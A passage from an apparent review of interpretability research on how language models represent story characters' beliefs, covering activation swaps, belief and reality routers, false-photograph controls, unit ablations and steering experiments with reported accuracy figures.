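The result doesn't depend much on the attribute named in the stories, the layer, the story sample or the model size. Transfer was 0.94 in Qwen2.5-14B when the stories named materials instead of colours, and between 0.80 and 0.97 at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B, from a quarter to three quarters of the way up the network. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models met the accuracy minimums on only one of the five story samples, but their transfer was between 0.81 and 0.92 on all five, compared with 0.89 to 0.96 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

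In the three main models, the subspaces trained on belief and on reality share about three directions. A code for four colours needs at most three, because the differences between four points span at most three dimensions. So the shared part may encode only the colour, as expected if belief and reality use the same code.

The model can use the same code for both colours and still keep them separate by storing blue and red at different tokens. A more direct test, which the transfer scores don't cover, would change Anna's colour to green and check that the same story still gives "red" for reality.

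What we can infer about storage from the scores depends on where the swap takes place, and Steele and colleagues describe that location in two ways. Their methods section puts the swap at the answer token, when the model answers. Their results refer to the value token, and the probe they compare with the swap reads the colour words in the story.

Swapping blue for green at a colour word is close to retyping the word, so the answer to any question that depends on the word should change, even if the model later copies the colour into a separate store for beliefs. At the last token, the directions may simply make the model say "green", whatever the question. This is less likely at the lower layers tested, because in Prakash and colleagues' experiments on Llama, the answer word reached the last token only about 70% of the way up the layers. The swaps revealed no colour code specific to beliefs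 where they were made, but there could be one elsewhere in the model.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

Steele and colleagues ran the same kind of test between asserted and derived beliefs. In the base models, directions trained on one kind controlled the other at 0.74 to 0.97 of their own range. They concluded that both kinds fill the same value slot, asserted beliefs directly and derived beliefs through a lookback to what the character saw.

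In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directions trained on derived beliefs transferred to asserted ones at 0.89, but transfer the other way was only 0.47. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning enlarges the part of the representation that only derived beliefs use. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because transfer was nearly equal both ways in OLMo-2, which was also instruction-tuned. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion paper on other contexts such as pictures and hypotheticals, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that the size and direction of these asymmetries vary between models, and drew no conclusions from them.

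The two subspaces overlap only partly. Their three best-aligned pairs of directions have cosines of 0.53 to 0.59, or angles of about 54 to 58 degrees, and the remaining pairs have cosines below 0.1, which makes them nearly perpendicular. The overlap is still much greater than chance, since even the best-aligned pair from two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-entry vector would usually have a cosine below 0.1. Partial overlap can produce high transfer because the swap only has to push the donor's colour ahead of the other three.

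The location of the swap matters even more here. In the selective-visibility stories, the text names both colours before it states what Carol saw, so the vectors at "blue" and "red" can't contain anything about her belief. If the swap takes place at those words, the experiment shows that painted colours and believed colours share a code and that the model chooses between them later. The model could only have written Carol's inferred belief into a slot at a later token.

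### Changing the frame without changing the colour

If the model encodes blue the same way in both frames, something else must lead it to answer "blue" for Anna and "red" for the world. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last token of the prompt. In the original story, Anna believes the red cup is blue, and the text ends with "The cup is", which the models usually complete with the real colour. The researchers copied a small subspace into that last token from a donor about a different object in a different colour, such as one stating that someone believes a bowl is green.

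| What the copied subspace carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses here | red |
| The donor's colour | green |
| The belief frame | blue |

The answer was "blue" in every case, never the donor's colour. The reverse test worked equally well. When the researchers copied from a donor about reality into a question that the model would otherwise answer with Anna's belief, the answer became "red". Both results held in all the models, with 90 test stories each. The models gave the expected colour a probability of about 0.99 on average and the donor's colour less than 0.08.

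As with the "beer" answer in the lookback experiments, the word comes from the original story, and the donor only determines how it is chosen. A marker for "the first colour in the story" couldn't explain the result, since the order of the two clauses was random, but a signal meaning "give the other colour" could explain it, because each story has only two colours.

In the next test, the subspace that turns the answer towards Anna's belief (the belief router) proved largely separate from the one that turns it towards the facts (the reality router). This counts against a general signal for "the other colour", which should use the same directions in both tests. Using the wrong router recovered at most 0.20 of the right one's effect in the figures for individual models, and none in Mistral-7B. The paper elsewhere gives a maximum of 0.28 for the additional Qwen runs, still below the limit of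 0.30 that the researchers set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2.

The best-aligned directions of the two routers have cosines of 0.19 to 0.28, so they are close to perpendicular but slightly more aligned than random directions would be. Some of the separation may also come from the questions, because the belief router starts from an opening that doesn't mention Anna, and the reality router starts from one that the model already answers with a belief.

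The donor's colour is absent partly because training rewards directions that change the frame and bring out the original story's own colour, which selects against any that carry green. Steele and colleagues note in the companion paper that training a router to distinguish two contexts isolates the difference between them by construction. The experiment therefore shows that a model's activity contains directions that change the frame alone, and that they work on stories outside the training set. It doesn't show that the model uses those eight directions as a unit. The directions aren't tied to a single verb, though, since in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a router trained on "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced".

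### Removing a router

Steele and colleagues removed these directions from runs with no donor story to test whether the models rely on them in ordinary use. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the removal.

| Model | Belief question | Reality question |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.6% → 0% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

Removing eight random directions, or a router from the wrong position, changed OLMo-2's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The Qwen figures are weaker evidence because the model was already getting 40% of the belief questions wrong.

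The researchers conclude that the models use the routers in normal operation. But a removal test can't prove this, as Makelov and colleagues showed with their three-unit network.

Setting the directions to zero may also do more than delete an instruction. After removal, the answers moved towards the other frame's colour, even for questions about reality. If removal only deleted the instruction to report reality, we might expect the model to fall back on its default, which in these stories is also reality. Instead, zero may act as a signal for the belief frame in later layers. Replacing the router's content with its average over both kinds of question would be a better test.

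In the Qwen models, the routers also failed the control in which copying the belief frame into a question about a belief should change nothing. Only three of five runs on Qwen2.5-7B met a stricter standard that included this control. On Mistral-7B, copying the router's subspace preserved 66.7% of answers and copying a random subspace preserved 63.3%, so the swap appears to do some damage whichever directions it uses. The failure means that the copied subspace contains more than an instruction to report the belief, but it doesn't explain the perfect scores in the main test, where the answer had to change to one particular colour.

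### A probe that reads the frame at the colour

The swaps suggest that the code for a colour doesn't depend on whether the colour appears in the belief clause or the reality clause. Yet when Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the vectors at the two colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it could tell which clause a colour came from with an accuracy of 1.000 in every layer from 1 to 28. With shuffled labels it did no better than chance, so the probe's flexibility doesn't explain its accuracy.

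The shared-code formula allows for both results. The swap replaces f, the part that holds the colour, but leaves g, the part that holds the frame, so the probe can still detect the frame. It's not surprising that the frame is there. In "Anna believes the cup is blue", the word "believes" comes before "blue", so attention in the first layer can copy information from "believes" to "blue".

Whether the model uses g is a separate question. Steele and colleagues conclude that the separation between belief and reality lies in the router, not in the value slot. But the router could find the right colour by matching "belief" in the question with "belief" at the colour word. In that case, the tag beside the colour would be as necessary as the router, even though the tag isn't in the eight directions that hold the colour.

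Feng and Steinhardt's experiments with people and countries suggest a way to test this. A researcher could swap only the frame information at "blue" and "red", leaving the colours where they are. If the model matches tags, it should answer "red" about Anna and "blue" about the world. If it finds the colours some other way, for instance by looking for whatever follows Anna's name, its answers should stay the same. Without such a test, the evidence for a shared colour code is good, but the experiments don't establish that the separation lies only in the routing.

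### Is the router a pointer?

A router that finds a value by matching a tag would closely resemble the pointer in a lookback. Steele and colleagues say that the two may be close, but that they can't conclude the two are the same, because they edited the residual stream at the question and didn't test how attention matches queries with keys. The companion paper goes further and describes the router and the lookback as two stages of one mechanism.

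The pointer account predicts the main router result without assuming a separate marker for belief. Suppose the ordering IDs work as they do in CausalToM. Anna is the first character and the cup is the first object, so "blue" has the address (1, 1), while "red" belongs to the cup but to no character. A donor about someone who believes a bowl is green also has the pointer (1, 1). Copying that pointer into the question about the cup would retrieve "blue", just as copying a belief frame would.

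A story with two believers could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue, Ben believes it is green, and it is really red. If the donor question asks about the second of two characters, a pointer should carry over "the second character" and produce Ben's answer, "green", whereas a router that only signals "belief" could not select between Anna and Ben.

The two accounts do agree that the model retrieves a colour when it needs it. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues gave each of two objects one colour in reality and another in a painting, then probed the model at a later mention of one object. The probe read that object's colours only 7 to 9 percentage points better than the other object's, and the advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The name "slot" is therefore slightly misleading, since the model doesn't seem to carry a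 filled slot forward through the text. These tests used models with about 3 billion parameters, smaller than those in the belief experiments.

A different method also provides evidence that models select beliefs and facts separately. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments on language models. In one experiment, the text states, for example, that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the question is either where James believes it is or where it really is. Pythia-1B correctly answered 86% of the questions about beliefs and 78% of those about facts. When the system disabled a single attention head in layer 4, accuracy fell to 34% on beliefs but only to 71% on facts. Disabling three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 instead reduced accuracy on facts to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

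Different heads clearly matter for the two questions, but the division may be between copying from the text and recalling from training, rather than between belief and reality. The model can answer the question about James by copying the city it has just read, but the fact isn't in the text, so the model has to recall it. One head that copies and a few that override the copy with stored knowledge would produce the same figures. This explanation can't account for the routers, because both answers are in the text in the colour stories.

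### Separate subspaces for interacting agents

Transformers can learn separate subspaces for different agents. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by pairs of simple automata, or agents. Each agent has a hidden state that affects its output, which becomes the other agent's input. The transformers receive both agents' outputs but not their hidden states, and learn to predict what comes next.

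To predict well, an observer has to estimate each hidden state. Suppose an agent is in state A or B with equal probability, and outputs a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. After seeing a 1, the observer should raise the probability of state A to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Ehrlich and colleagues call this estimate a belief, but it is the observer's belief about the agent, not the agent's own. The agents are rules for producing symbols, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to Anna thinking that a red cup is blue.

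They proved that if the observer sees both agents' outputs and its estimates for the two agents start out independent, the estimates stay independent. In the main experiment, one agent has three hidden states. The other has two, which the observer tracks together with that agent's last output, making four combinations. A joint estimate needs 3 × 4 − 1 = 11 numbers, while separate estimates need 2 + 3 = 5.

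The trained transformer, which had four layers, kept the estimates in separate subspaces. A linear probe could recover both almost perfectly, explaining at least 99.2% of their variation. To test whether the transformer used them, the researchers edited the vector at the last position:

1. Take the correct estimate for one agent at the same position in another sequence.
2. Subtract the current estimate, and convert the difference into a change to the transformer's vector.
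3. Add that change and leave the other agent's estimate alone.
4. Compare the new prediction with the exact answer for this combination of estimates.

The score uses D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

gap closed = 1 − D(edited prediction, target) ÷ D(unedited prediction, target).

The edit closed about 98% of the gap. This test is more demanding than changing "blue" to "green" because the target is an entire set of probabilities rather than a single word. Partial edits also produced the intermediate predictions that the mathematics requires. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the sequence pairs, whose predictions were too similar to tell apart.

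Ehrlich and colleagues found the subspaces by learning a map from the estimates to the transformer's vector, because inverting a probe that maps the vector to the estimates gave poor edits. They suspect the probes sometimes relied on small differences that correlate with the estimates but barely affect the output. Even with the better method, edits failed in two setups that included a particular two-state agent. In one of these, editing its partner left the prediction 41% further from the target than making no edit, and the researchers don't know why.

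Pretrained language models may form estimates of this kind too. *Beliefs in Feedback* covers only small transformers trained on artificial sequences, but *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports edits to similar estimates in large language models. These estimates of the hidden state also contain information about the next word, so an edit might work by changing the prediction directly. The researchers checked this by editing the estimates along directions that leave their next-word predictions unchanged, and still found a distinctive effect on the model's internal representations. A belief transplant that moves only the answer word has the same problem of changing the prediction directly.

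The separate subspaces are consistent with the shared value slot because the two tasks differ. Two agents' hidden states are different facts about the world, and each of the transformer's predictions requires estimates of both. Anna's belief and the cup's real colour are two possible answers about the same cup, drawn from the same four colours, and answering a question requires only one of them. A shared code with a way to select between the two colours suits that task well.

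The small transformers could provide a closer comparison if one agent had its own, sometimes outdated, estimate of the other's state. Researchers could then check whether the transformer keeps that agent's estimate apart from its own estimate of the truth. But separate subspaces might not appear. When Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on a related pair of agents and hid one agent's outputs, the estimates no longer separated mathematically. An ideal observer then needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8 to capture 95% of the variation in its estimates, and the number of dimensions the trained transformers used rose from 16 to about 27 on average.

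## Checking whether the transplanted state is specific to minds

In most false-belief stories, the character's belief was true earlier in the story. Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk because it did before the swap. A model could answer correctly by recording the pitcher's earlier contents and using that record whenever a question mentions someone who missed the change. Transplanting the record would change the answer as the belief hypothesis predicts, even though the record would be about the pitcher and not about Noor's mind.

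CausalToM has a similar problem. The ordering IDs that link Carla, the cup and coffee may record only which words go together. The name "Carla" could then work like the label on a box, and the transplants would succeed even if the model did not represent Carla as someone who can see things or be mistaken.

A state is specific to minds if the model uses it to track what characters believe but not to track the content of other things that describe the world. A researcher can test this by replacing the character with something that describes the world but has no mind.

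### The outdated photograph

Psychologists have used such a control since 1990, when Deborah Zaitchik devised the false-photograph task. A camera takes a picture of an object, someone moves the object, and the child must say where it is in the picture. The right answer is the old place, as it is when the question is about Sally's belief. Perner and Leekam (2008) recount in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false* that autistic children failed false-belief tests but passed this one, which led researchers to conclude that autism impairs a specific ability to reason about minds.

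Other outdated records can be used too. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a story about a printed bus schedule. The transit agency then moves Route 9 an hour later, and the model has to say whether the route departs earlier or later on the printed schedule.

The photograph can go in the donor story for a transplant. Suppose Anna watches Ben paint a red cup blue, so the model's answer is that Anna thinks the cup is blue. A researcher takes the state that marks a description as out of date from a donor story about a bowl in other colours and copies it into the model's run on Anna's story.

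| Donor story | Answer about Anna if the state is general | Answer if it is specific to minds |
|---|---|---|
| A character leaves before someone repaints the bowl | red | red |
| A camera photographs the bowl before someone repaints it | red | blue |

Only the photograph donor distinguishes the two hypotheses. But an answer of "blue" would be evidence for a mind-specific state only if the same donor could change the answer in another photograph story. Otherwise, the edit may not have worked.

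The photograph isn't a perfect match for a false belief. *Non-specificity and theory of mind* (Iao and Leekam, 2014) explains that a photograph is true of the moment it was taken, whereas a false belief misrepresents its subject. A model might treat the two differently for that reason alone. Perner and Leekam argue that the proper equivalent is a false sign, such as a notice that still gives a meeting's old room. The bus schedule is closer to this notice than to a photograph, because it is supposed to be right about today's buses.

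Evidence from people is also mixed. In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues gave 11 patients a false-belief test and a closely matched photograph test. The patients who had selective difficulty with false beliefs also had difficulty with the photographs.

### The same attention heads for beliefs and photographs

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis from Dartmouth College, applied the photograph control to the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It covers only that model, but it addresses the question more directly than most of the larger studies.

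Sahin wrote matched sets of prompts that vary the character's belief, the state of the world and the correct answer. One of the methods is representational similarity analysis, which measures how similar the activity is across prompts. A head that stores the believed place should respond similarly whenever Sally believes the marble is in the basket, wherever it really is. A head that tracks whether belief and reality differ should respond similarly whether Sally believes the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, or the reverse.

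Sahin found a group of heads in the middle layers that track differences between an initial representation and the current state of the world. Causal tests showed that these heads matter both when the initial representation is a character's belief and when it is a photograph. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieves the answer word, and the two groups work together. Sahin concludes that the model may solve these problems with a general mechanism for detecting when a representation differs from reality.

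The middle-layer heads matter for both beliefs and photographs, which is evidence against a mind-specific mechanism, at least for this step. Other components could still handle only beliefs, and one head could process beliefs and photographs in different subspaces. A transplant from a photograph story into a belief story would test whether the heads use the same code for both.

Detecting a divergence also isn't enough to determine what someone believes. In a story with two places, a model that detects that Sally's belief differs from the truth can answer correctly by choosing the other place. If the marble goes from the basket to the box and then to a drawer, and Sally sees only the first move, the model has to work out which of the two earlier places she thinks it is in. Stories like this would show how much of belief tracking the divergence heads can account for.

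### One router for beliefs, paintings and hypotheticals

Steele and colleagues asked in their companion paper whether the router that selects a character's belief also works for paintings, the past and hypotheticals. They took the idea from the linguist Gilles Fauconnier, who argued that phrases such as "in the painting" and "Alice believes" each open a separate context in which a familiar object can have different properties.

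The researchers trained eight directions to control a model's answers in one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", then tested the same directions in the other kinds. If the router is specific to minds, it should work poorly outside beliefs, and directions trained on hypotheticals should have little effect on answers about beliefs.

| Model | Layer of the swap | Success in other contexts | Transfer |
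|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34 of 36 | 81–85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 19 of 32 | 92% | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 13 of 22 | 79–84% | 0.71 |

Random directions succeeded in 28% to 38% of cases. The average transfer in all three models exceeded 0.7, the level the researchers chose in advance as evidence of a shared mechanism, although the lowest runs on Qwen and Falcon3 fell slightly short. Directions trained on the past also worked for the future, with success rates of 81% to 90%. Only directions trained on paintings transferred less well.

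Transfer between beliefs and hypotheticals was slightly better (by 0.03 to 0.09) than the usual transfer between different classes of context. A probe gave a similar result. Related contexts, such as "in the past" and "yesterday", resembled each other, but belief was no further from the hypotheticals than other classes were. Each class contained only two or three kinds of context, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

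These figures may overstate how much of the router is shared, because the swap might transfer the colour itself. This is a particular concern for Qwen because the swap is at layer 34, after the heads in layers 31 to 33 that write the colours to the output. In Falcon3, the swap comes well before the corresponding heads in layers 19 to 21, so its lower score is probably more informative. For paintings, Steele and colleagues tested for this directly by using a donor with a different colour, and the models still gave the original story's colour. That test doesn't cover transfer from hypotheticals to beliefs.

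A shared router could also be little more than a signal for "not reality", much like the divergence Sahin describes. The models do make finer distinctions when one context is built on another. Directions that select what Alice used to believe had no effect on what she believes now, and vice versa. But the models showed the same separation for a photograph of a painting, where nobody believes anything, so this ability isn't specific to minds either.

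Steele and colleagues say they didn't test substituting one description of an object for another, which affects beliefs and pictures differently. Suppose the cup on the shelf is also the prize for a race, and Anna doesn't know this. A photograph of the cup is still a photograph of the prize, but Anna can believe that the cup on the shelf is blue without believing that the prize is blue. A subspace that handled this difference for beliefs, and had no role in stories about photographs, would be much better evidence for a mind-specific mechanism.

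### Units that respond to social stories

The best case for machinery devoted to minds comes from a method borrowed from brain imaging, in which researchers look for brain regions that respond more to false-belief stories than to false-photograph stories. Tsvilodub and colleagues applied this method to 20 language models. They selected the units (single entries in a layer's output vector) whose activity differed most between social and control stories, up to 1% of the total, and set them to zero. They then tested the models on theory of mind and on pragmatic language, where the listener has to work out what a speaker means, as with irony and indirect requests.

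They hypothesize that both abilities depend on a shared "social world model". If so, removing the units should impair both, do more harm than removing the least responsive units, and leave general language ability intact.

The control tasks for beliefs and desires include outdated photographs and schedules, descriptions of people, descriptions of objects, and events with a hidden mechanical cause. Another set of controls uses the same story twice and changes only the question. In one example, a glitch turns Nora's fair offer in a bargaining game into 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The social question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he ends up with.

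Averaged over models and methods, removing the selected units lowered performance on theory of mind and pragmatics. On the scale of the statistical model, the drops were 0.25 and 0.30, only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than the drops from removing the least responsive units. General language ability didn't fall reliably, but the researchers couldn't establish that pragmatics fell more than general language did. They had predicted this difference, and it was the prediction that mattered most for the claim that the mechanism is specifically social.

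The role of the photograph control also depends on how they selected the units. Their simpler method pools all the control stories, so a unit can qualify mainly because it responds differently to descriptions of objects. The stricter method requires a unit to distinguish every social condition from every control condition, including beliefs from photographs. With this method, the extra harm from removing the belief units was only marginal.

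The most serious problem for the social interpretation came from an additional test on 13 of the models. For most sets of units, removing them hurt performance most on entity tracking, a task about which object is in which box. Removing units devoted to minds should not have hurt performance on that task. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may rely on shared entity tracking as well as on social reasoning. That would fit Prakash and colleagues' account, in which the model answers questions about beliefs by binding each character to an object and its state.

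An earlier study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), used ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories to select units in 11 language models. Removing these units harmed theory of mind no more than removing random ones. Units that responded to hard arithmetic mattered more for the belief tests than the units selected with the stories. Tsvilodub and colleagues used 100 stories for each condition, which may be why they found an effect and Jamaa and colleagues didn't.

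*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that setting units to zero can harm a model for reasons unrelated to the units' importance, for example when some of them normally have extreme values. A transplant avoids this problem because the replacement values come from another story.

### Heads for stated beliefs in Pythia and OLMo

In the Mechanist system's experiment about James and the World Cup final, different attention heads mattered for what James believes and for where the final really is. Wang and colleagues call an answer about James's view an attributed belief and an answer about the real place a personal belief, although the second question is about the world, not anyone's view of it.

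The system ranked heads by how strongly the right answer's score depends on their parameters, and excluded heads that also matter for plain factual questions. It then masked the remaining candidates by setting their output to zero. A group of heads counted as localized if masking it lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points on its own task and by no more than 10 on each of the other two.

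| Model | Heads for attributed belief | Heads for personal belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | one, in layer 4 | three, in layers 7, 9 and 12 |
| Pythia-2.8B | one, in layer 5 | 25 |
| OLMo-1B | one, in layer 2 | three, in layers 9 and 11 |
| OLMo-7B | one, in layer 2 | 25 |

In Pythia-1B, masking either group of heads lowered accuracy on its own task by more than 50 percentage points. Masking random heads changed little, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, so neither drop comes from general damage to the model.

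However, neither task has a version without a mind. The question about James could be replaced with one about an outdated brochure that says the final is in Los Angeles. If the model still answered correctly with the layer-4 head masked, the head would be a good candidate for a mind-specific component. If masking caused errors here too, the head would more likely help the model copy a claim from the text, whether the claim came from a person or an object.

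Copying is the more likely explanation, partly because the heads for attributed belief come so early. In two small Qwen models, the system found them in the first layer, where a head has access to little more than the individual words and their positions. A head there could detect "believes" or a repeated name, but it couldn't yet use a representation of what James knows.

### What models learn first

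In Pythia-1B, accuracy on attributed beliefs was high after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, while accuracy on personal beliefs improved later and more gradually. Masking the attributed-belief head did more damage as training continued. The model could therefore report attributed beliefs before it depended so heavily on that head.

Inferring a belief takes much longer to learn. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested Pythia and OLMo 2 models at many points in training, using the 192 passages on which Trott and colleagues had tested 41 models. The Pythia models stayed at chance at every size. Pythia can therefore have an attention head for reporting what James believes when the text states it, yet be unable to infer a belief from what a character saw.

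The larger OLMo 2 models did learn the belief task, late in training. The 13-billion-parameter version generally learned to report where an object was at the start and end of the story earlier, and reached higher accuracy on those questions. We would expect this order if belief tracking builds on a general record of events, but also if a mind-specific component needs such a record, so we can't distinguish between these explanations from the timing. If accuracy on false beliefs had risen first, a general record would be a much less plausible explanation.

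The model's errors are more informative. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. After "David thinks the wine is in the", the model tended to favour the garage, which is correct. After "David goes to get the wine from the", it wrongly favoured the fridge at the end of the main phase of training. It also favoured the garage after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", although she had moved the wine herself. In the researchers' analysis of questions about Marta, the word "thinks" changed the odds between the two places by a factor of about nine, and whether David knew about the move changed them by a factor of about two and a half.

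A mechanism that represented each character's mind should have kept David's ignorance separate from Marta's knowledge. The errors look more like a general association between "thinks" and the old place. The model also had trouble identifying who first put the wine in the garage, even though that was David, whose beliefs it tracked best. Later training improved its answers about David when the question didn't contain "thinks", so it depended less on the verb in those cases. But the bias towards the old place after "thinks" remained, even when the character had seen the move.

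## Steering beliefs without a donor story

Steering needs no donor story, and researchers can try it on models that fail false-belief questions, whereas transplant experiments have to leave those models out. Researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that correlates with a character's belief, add it while the model answers, and check whether the model gets more questions right. Most of this work builds on the 2024 experiments in which Zhu and colleagues trained probes on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B.

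### From a probe to a push

The researchers paired each BigToM story with a statement about the object and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Each pair has two labels, one for whether the statement is true from the character's point of view and one for whether an all-knowing reader would call it true.

| What Noor sees | Statement: the pitcher contains | True for Noor | True for the reader |
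|---|---|---|---|
| The swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
| The swap | oat milk | no | no |
| Nothing | almond milk | no | yes |
| Nothing | oat milk | yes | no |

For each head, a probe computes the probability that the statement is true:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the head's output, and w and b are learned in training. A probe for Noor's view can't succeed by detecting a single word, because the statement about almond milk is true for her in one story and false in the other. In Mistral-7B, many heads gave accurate probes for the reader's view. For the character's view, most heads were no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

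Another set of probes sorted the pairs into all four rows of the table. The most important direction in the steering experiments separates the character's view from the reader's. It comes from the last row, where the statement is true for the character and false for the reader.

To steer the model, the researchers chose the K heads with the most accurate probes and added the probe's direction to their outputs at every step of the answer. Leaving out the MLP, the edited layer computes

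r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Σₕ Qₕ(zₕ + α σₕ θₕ).

In this formula, zₕ is the normal output of head h, and Qₕ is the matrix that converts it for the residual stream. θₕ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, or zero for heads that the researchers didn't choose. σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. The strength, α, is therefore measured in standard deviations. If σₕ is 0.4, α = 15 adds 15 × 0.4 = 6 to the head's output along the direction.

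Zhu and colleagues picked K and α by trying a grid of values. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to other models with strengths of 10 to 20. An ordinary story would almost never move a head's activation that far, whereas a transplant copies a value the model produced itself.

### Why false-belief accuracy misleads

The table shows the percentage of questions about a character's belief that each model answered correctly. "Both" is joint accuracy, the share of scenarios in which the model answered both the true-belief and the false-belief versions correctly.

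| Direction added | Mistral: true | Mistral: false | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true | DeepSeek: false | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "true for the reader" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "true for the character, false for the reader" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

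Random directions barely changed Mistral's scores, so its gains don't come from merely disturbing the heads. The direction for the character's view alone also did little. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong signal for the reader's view outweighs it. This direction may also fail because it pushes the model to treat any statement as true for Noor, which doesn't favour either answer. The direction that separates the two views favours the old contents, since only they can be both believed and false.

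Steering away from the reader's view raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy by 16 points, about half the gain from the separating direction, even though the labels for the reader's view don't depend on the character. Steering the model away from the pitcher's real contents is enough to make it say "oat milk". Because no statement in a true-belief story is both believed and false, steering along the separating direction favours a wrong answer there. Mistral's true-belief accuracy fell by 10 points, partly because it gave more replies that the grading couldn't recognise.

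Steering raised DeepSeek's joint accuracy by only one point, slightly less than steering with a random direction did. DeepSeek's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, so that score alone would make steering look successful on this model too. The three scores give the share of scenarios with each outcome. For example, if DeepSeek got 74% of the false-belief versions right and both versions right in 38% of scenarios, it got only the false-belief version right in 36%.

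| Right answers in a scenario | Mistral before | Mistral after | DeepSeek before | DeepSeek after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 31% | 58% | 37% | 38% |
| Only true belief | 64% | 27% | 36% | 25% |
| Only false belief | 2% | 8% | 10% | 36% |
| Neither | 3% | 7% | 17% | 1% |

Nearly all of DeepSeek's gain is in the third row. In these scenarios, the model named the old contents whether or not the character had seen the change, except when its other reply was unusable. The share of scenarios with exactly one right answer rose from 46% to 61%, so DeepSeek's answers depended less on what the character saw. Mistral's share fell from 66% to 35%.

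A simple example shows how one kind of push can have both effects. Suppose a language model gives each story a score, and names the old contents if the score is above 0 and the new contents if it is below. The score is −3 when Noor sees the swap and −1 when she doesn't, so the answer is "almond milk" both times. Adding 2 changes the scores to −1 and 1, and both answers are right. Adding 4 changes them to 1 and 3, and the answer is "oat milk" both times. The scores always differ by 2, so the push only changes where they lie relative to 0.

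On this reading, Mistral's higher joint accuracy is evidence that the unedited model already represented what the character had seen, even in many scenarios where its answers didn't reflect it. The higher accuracy doesn't show that the added direction encodes what the character believes.

Zhu and colleagues also used the directions found with these questions on two other types of question. For questions about what the character will do next, joint accuracy rose from 26% to 33% in Mistral and from 31% to 37% in DeepSeek. For questions about what the character believes, given what they did next, joint accuracy rose from 16% to 22% in Mistral, while true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 73%. DeepSeek's joint accuracy on these questions went from 29% to 28%, and a random direction gave 32%.

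*Agentic Large Language Models* interprets the transfer as suggesting that the represented beliefs causally affect behaviour. The gains show that the directions influence answers to questions other than those they came from. However, in the false-belief version of all three question types, the right answer fits a character who is unaware of any change, so a general push towards the original state of affairs would also transfer.

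### Averages instead of probes

Bortoletto and colleagues extended the work to 12 models, six from the Llama-2 family and six from the Pythia family. They trained probes on the residual stream and checked that the probes weren't memorising the data. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels stayed at chance, and probes restricted to a few of the activity's main directions kept most of their accuracy. Probes for the character's belief were more accurate in larger models and in fine-tuned ones, with fine-tuning adding up to 29 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model.

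The probes for the character's belief were also fragile. Their accuracy generally fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or added an unrelated statement from another story. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story didn't help. Probes for the reader's view stayed at around 95% accuracy or higher. These tests covered only the probes, so they don't show whether a steering direction would still work with such prompts.

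To improve the answers, the team used contrastive activation addition, which needs no probes. It averages the difference in residual-stream activity between right and wrong answers to the same stories:

v = average of [a(story, right answer) − a(story, wrong answer)]

The researcher adds α times v at one layer for every token after the prompt, where v is the average difference between a right and a wrong answer. The values of α used here were mostly between 1 and 2. The table compares the method with probe steering on questions about what the character believes.

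| Model | Edit | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | None | 52% | 44% | 35% |
| | Probe direction | 52% | 45% | 35% |
| | Average difference | 85% | 88% | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | None | 84% | 56% | 47% |
| | Probe direction | 84% | 65% | 59% |
| | Average difference | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama-2-70B | None | 90% | 87% | 78% |
| | Probe direction | 90% | 90% | 78% |
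| | Average difference | 99% | 97% | 95% |

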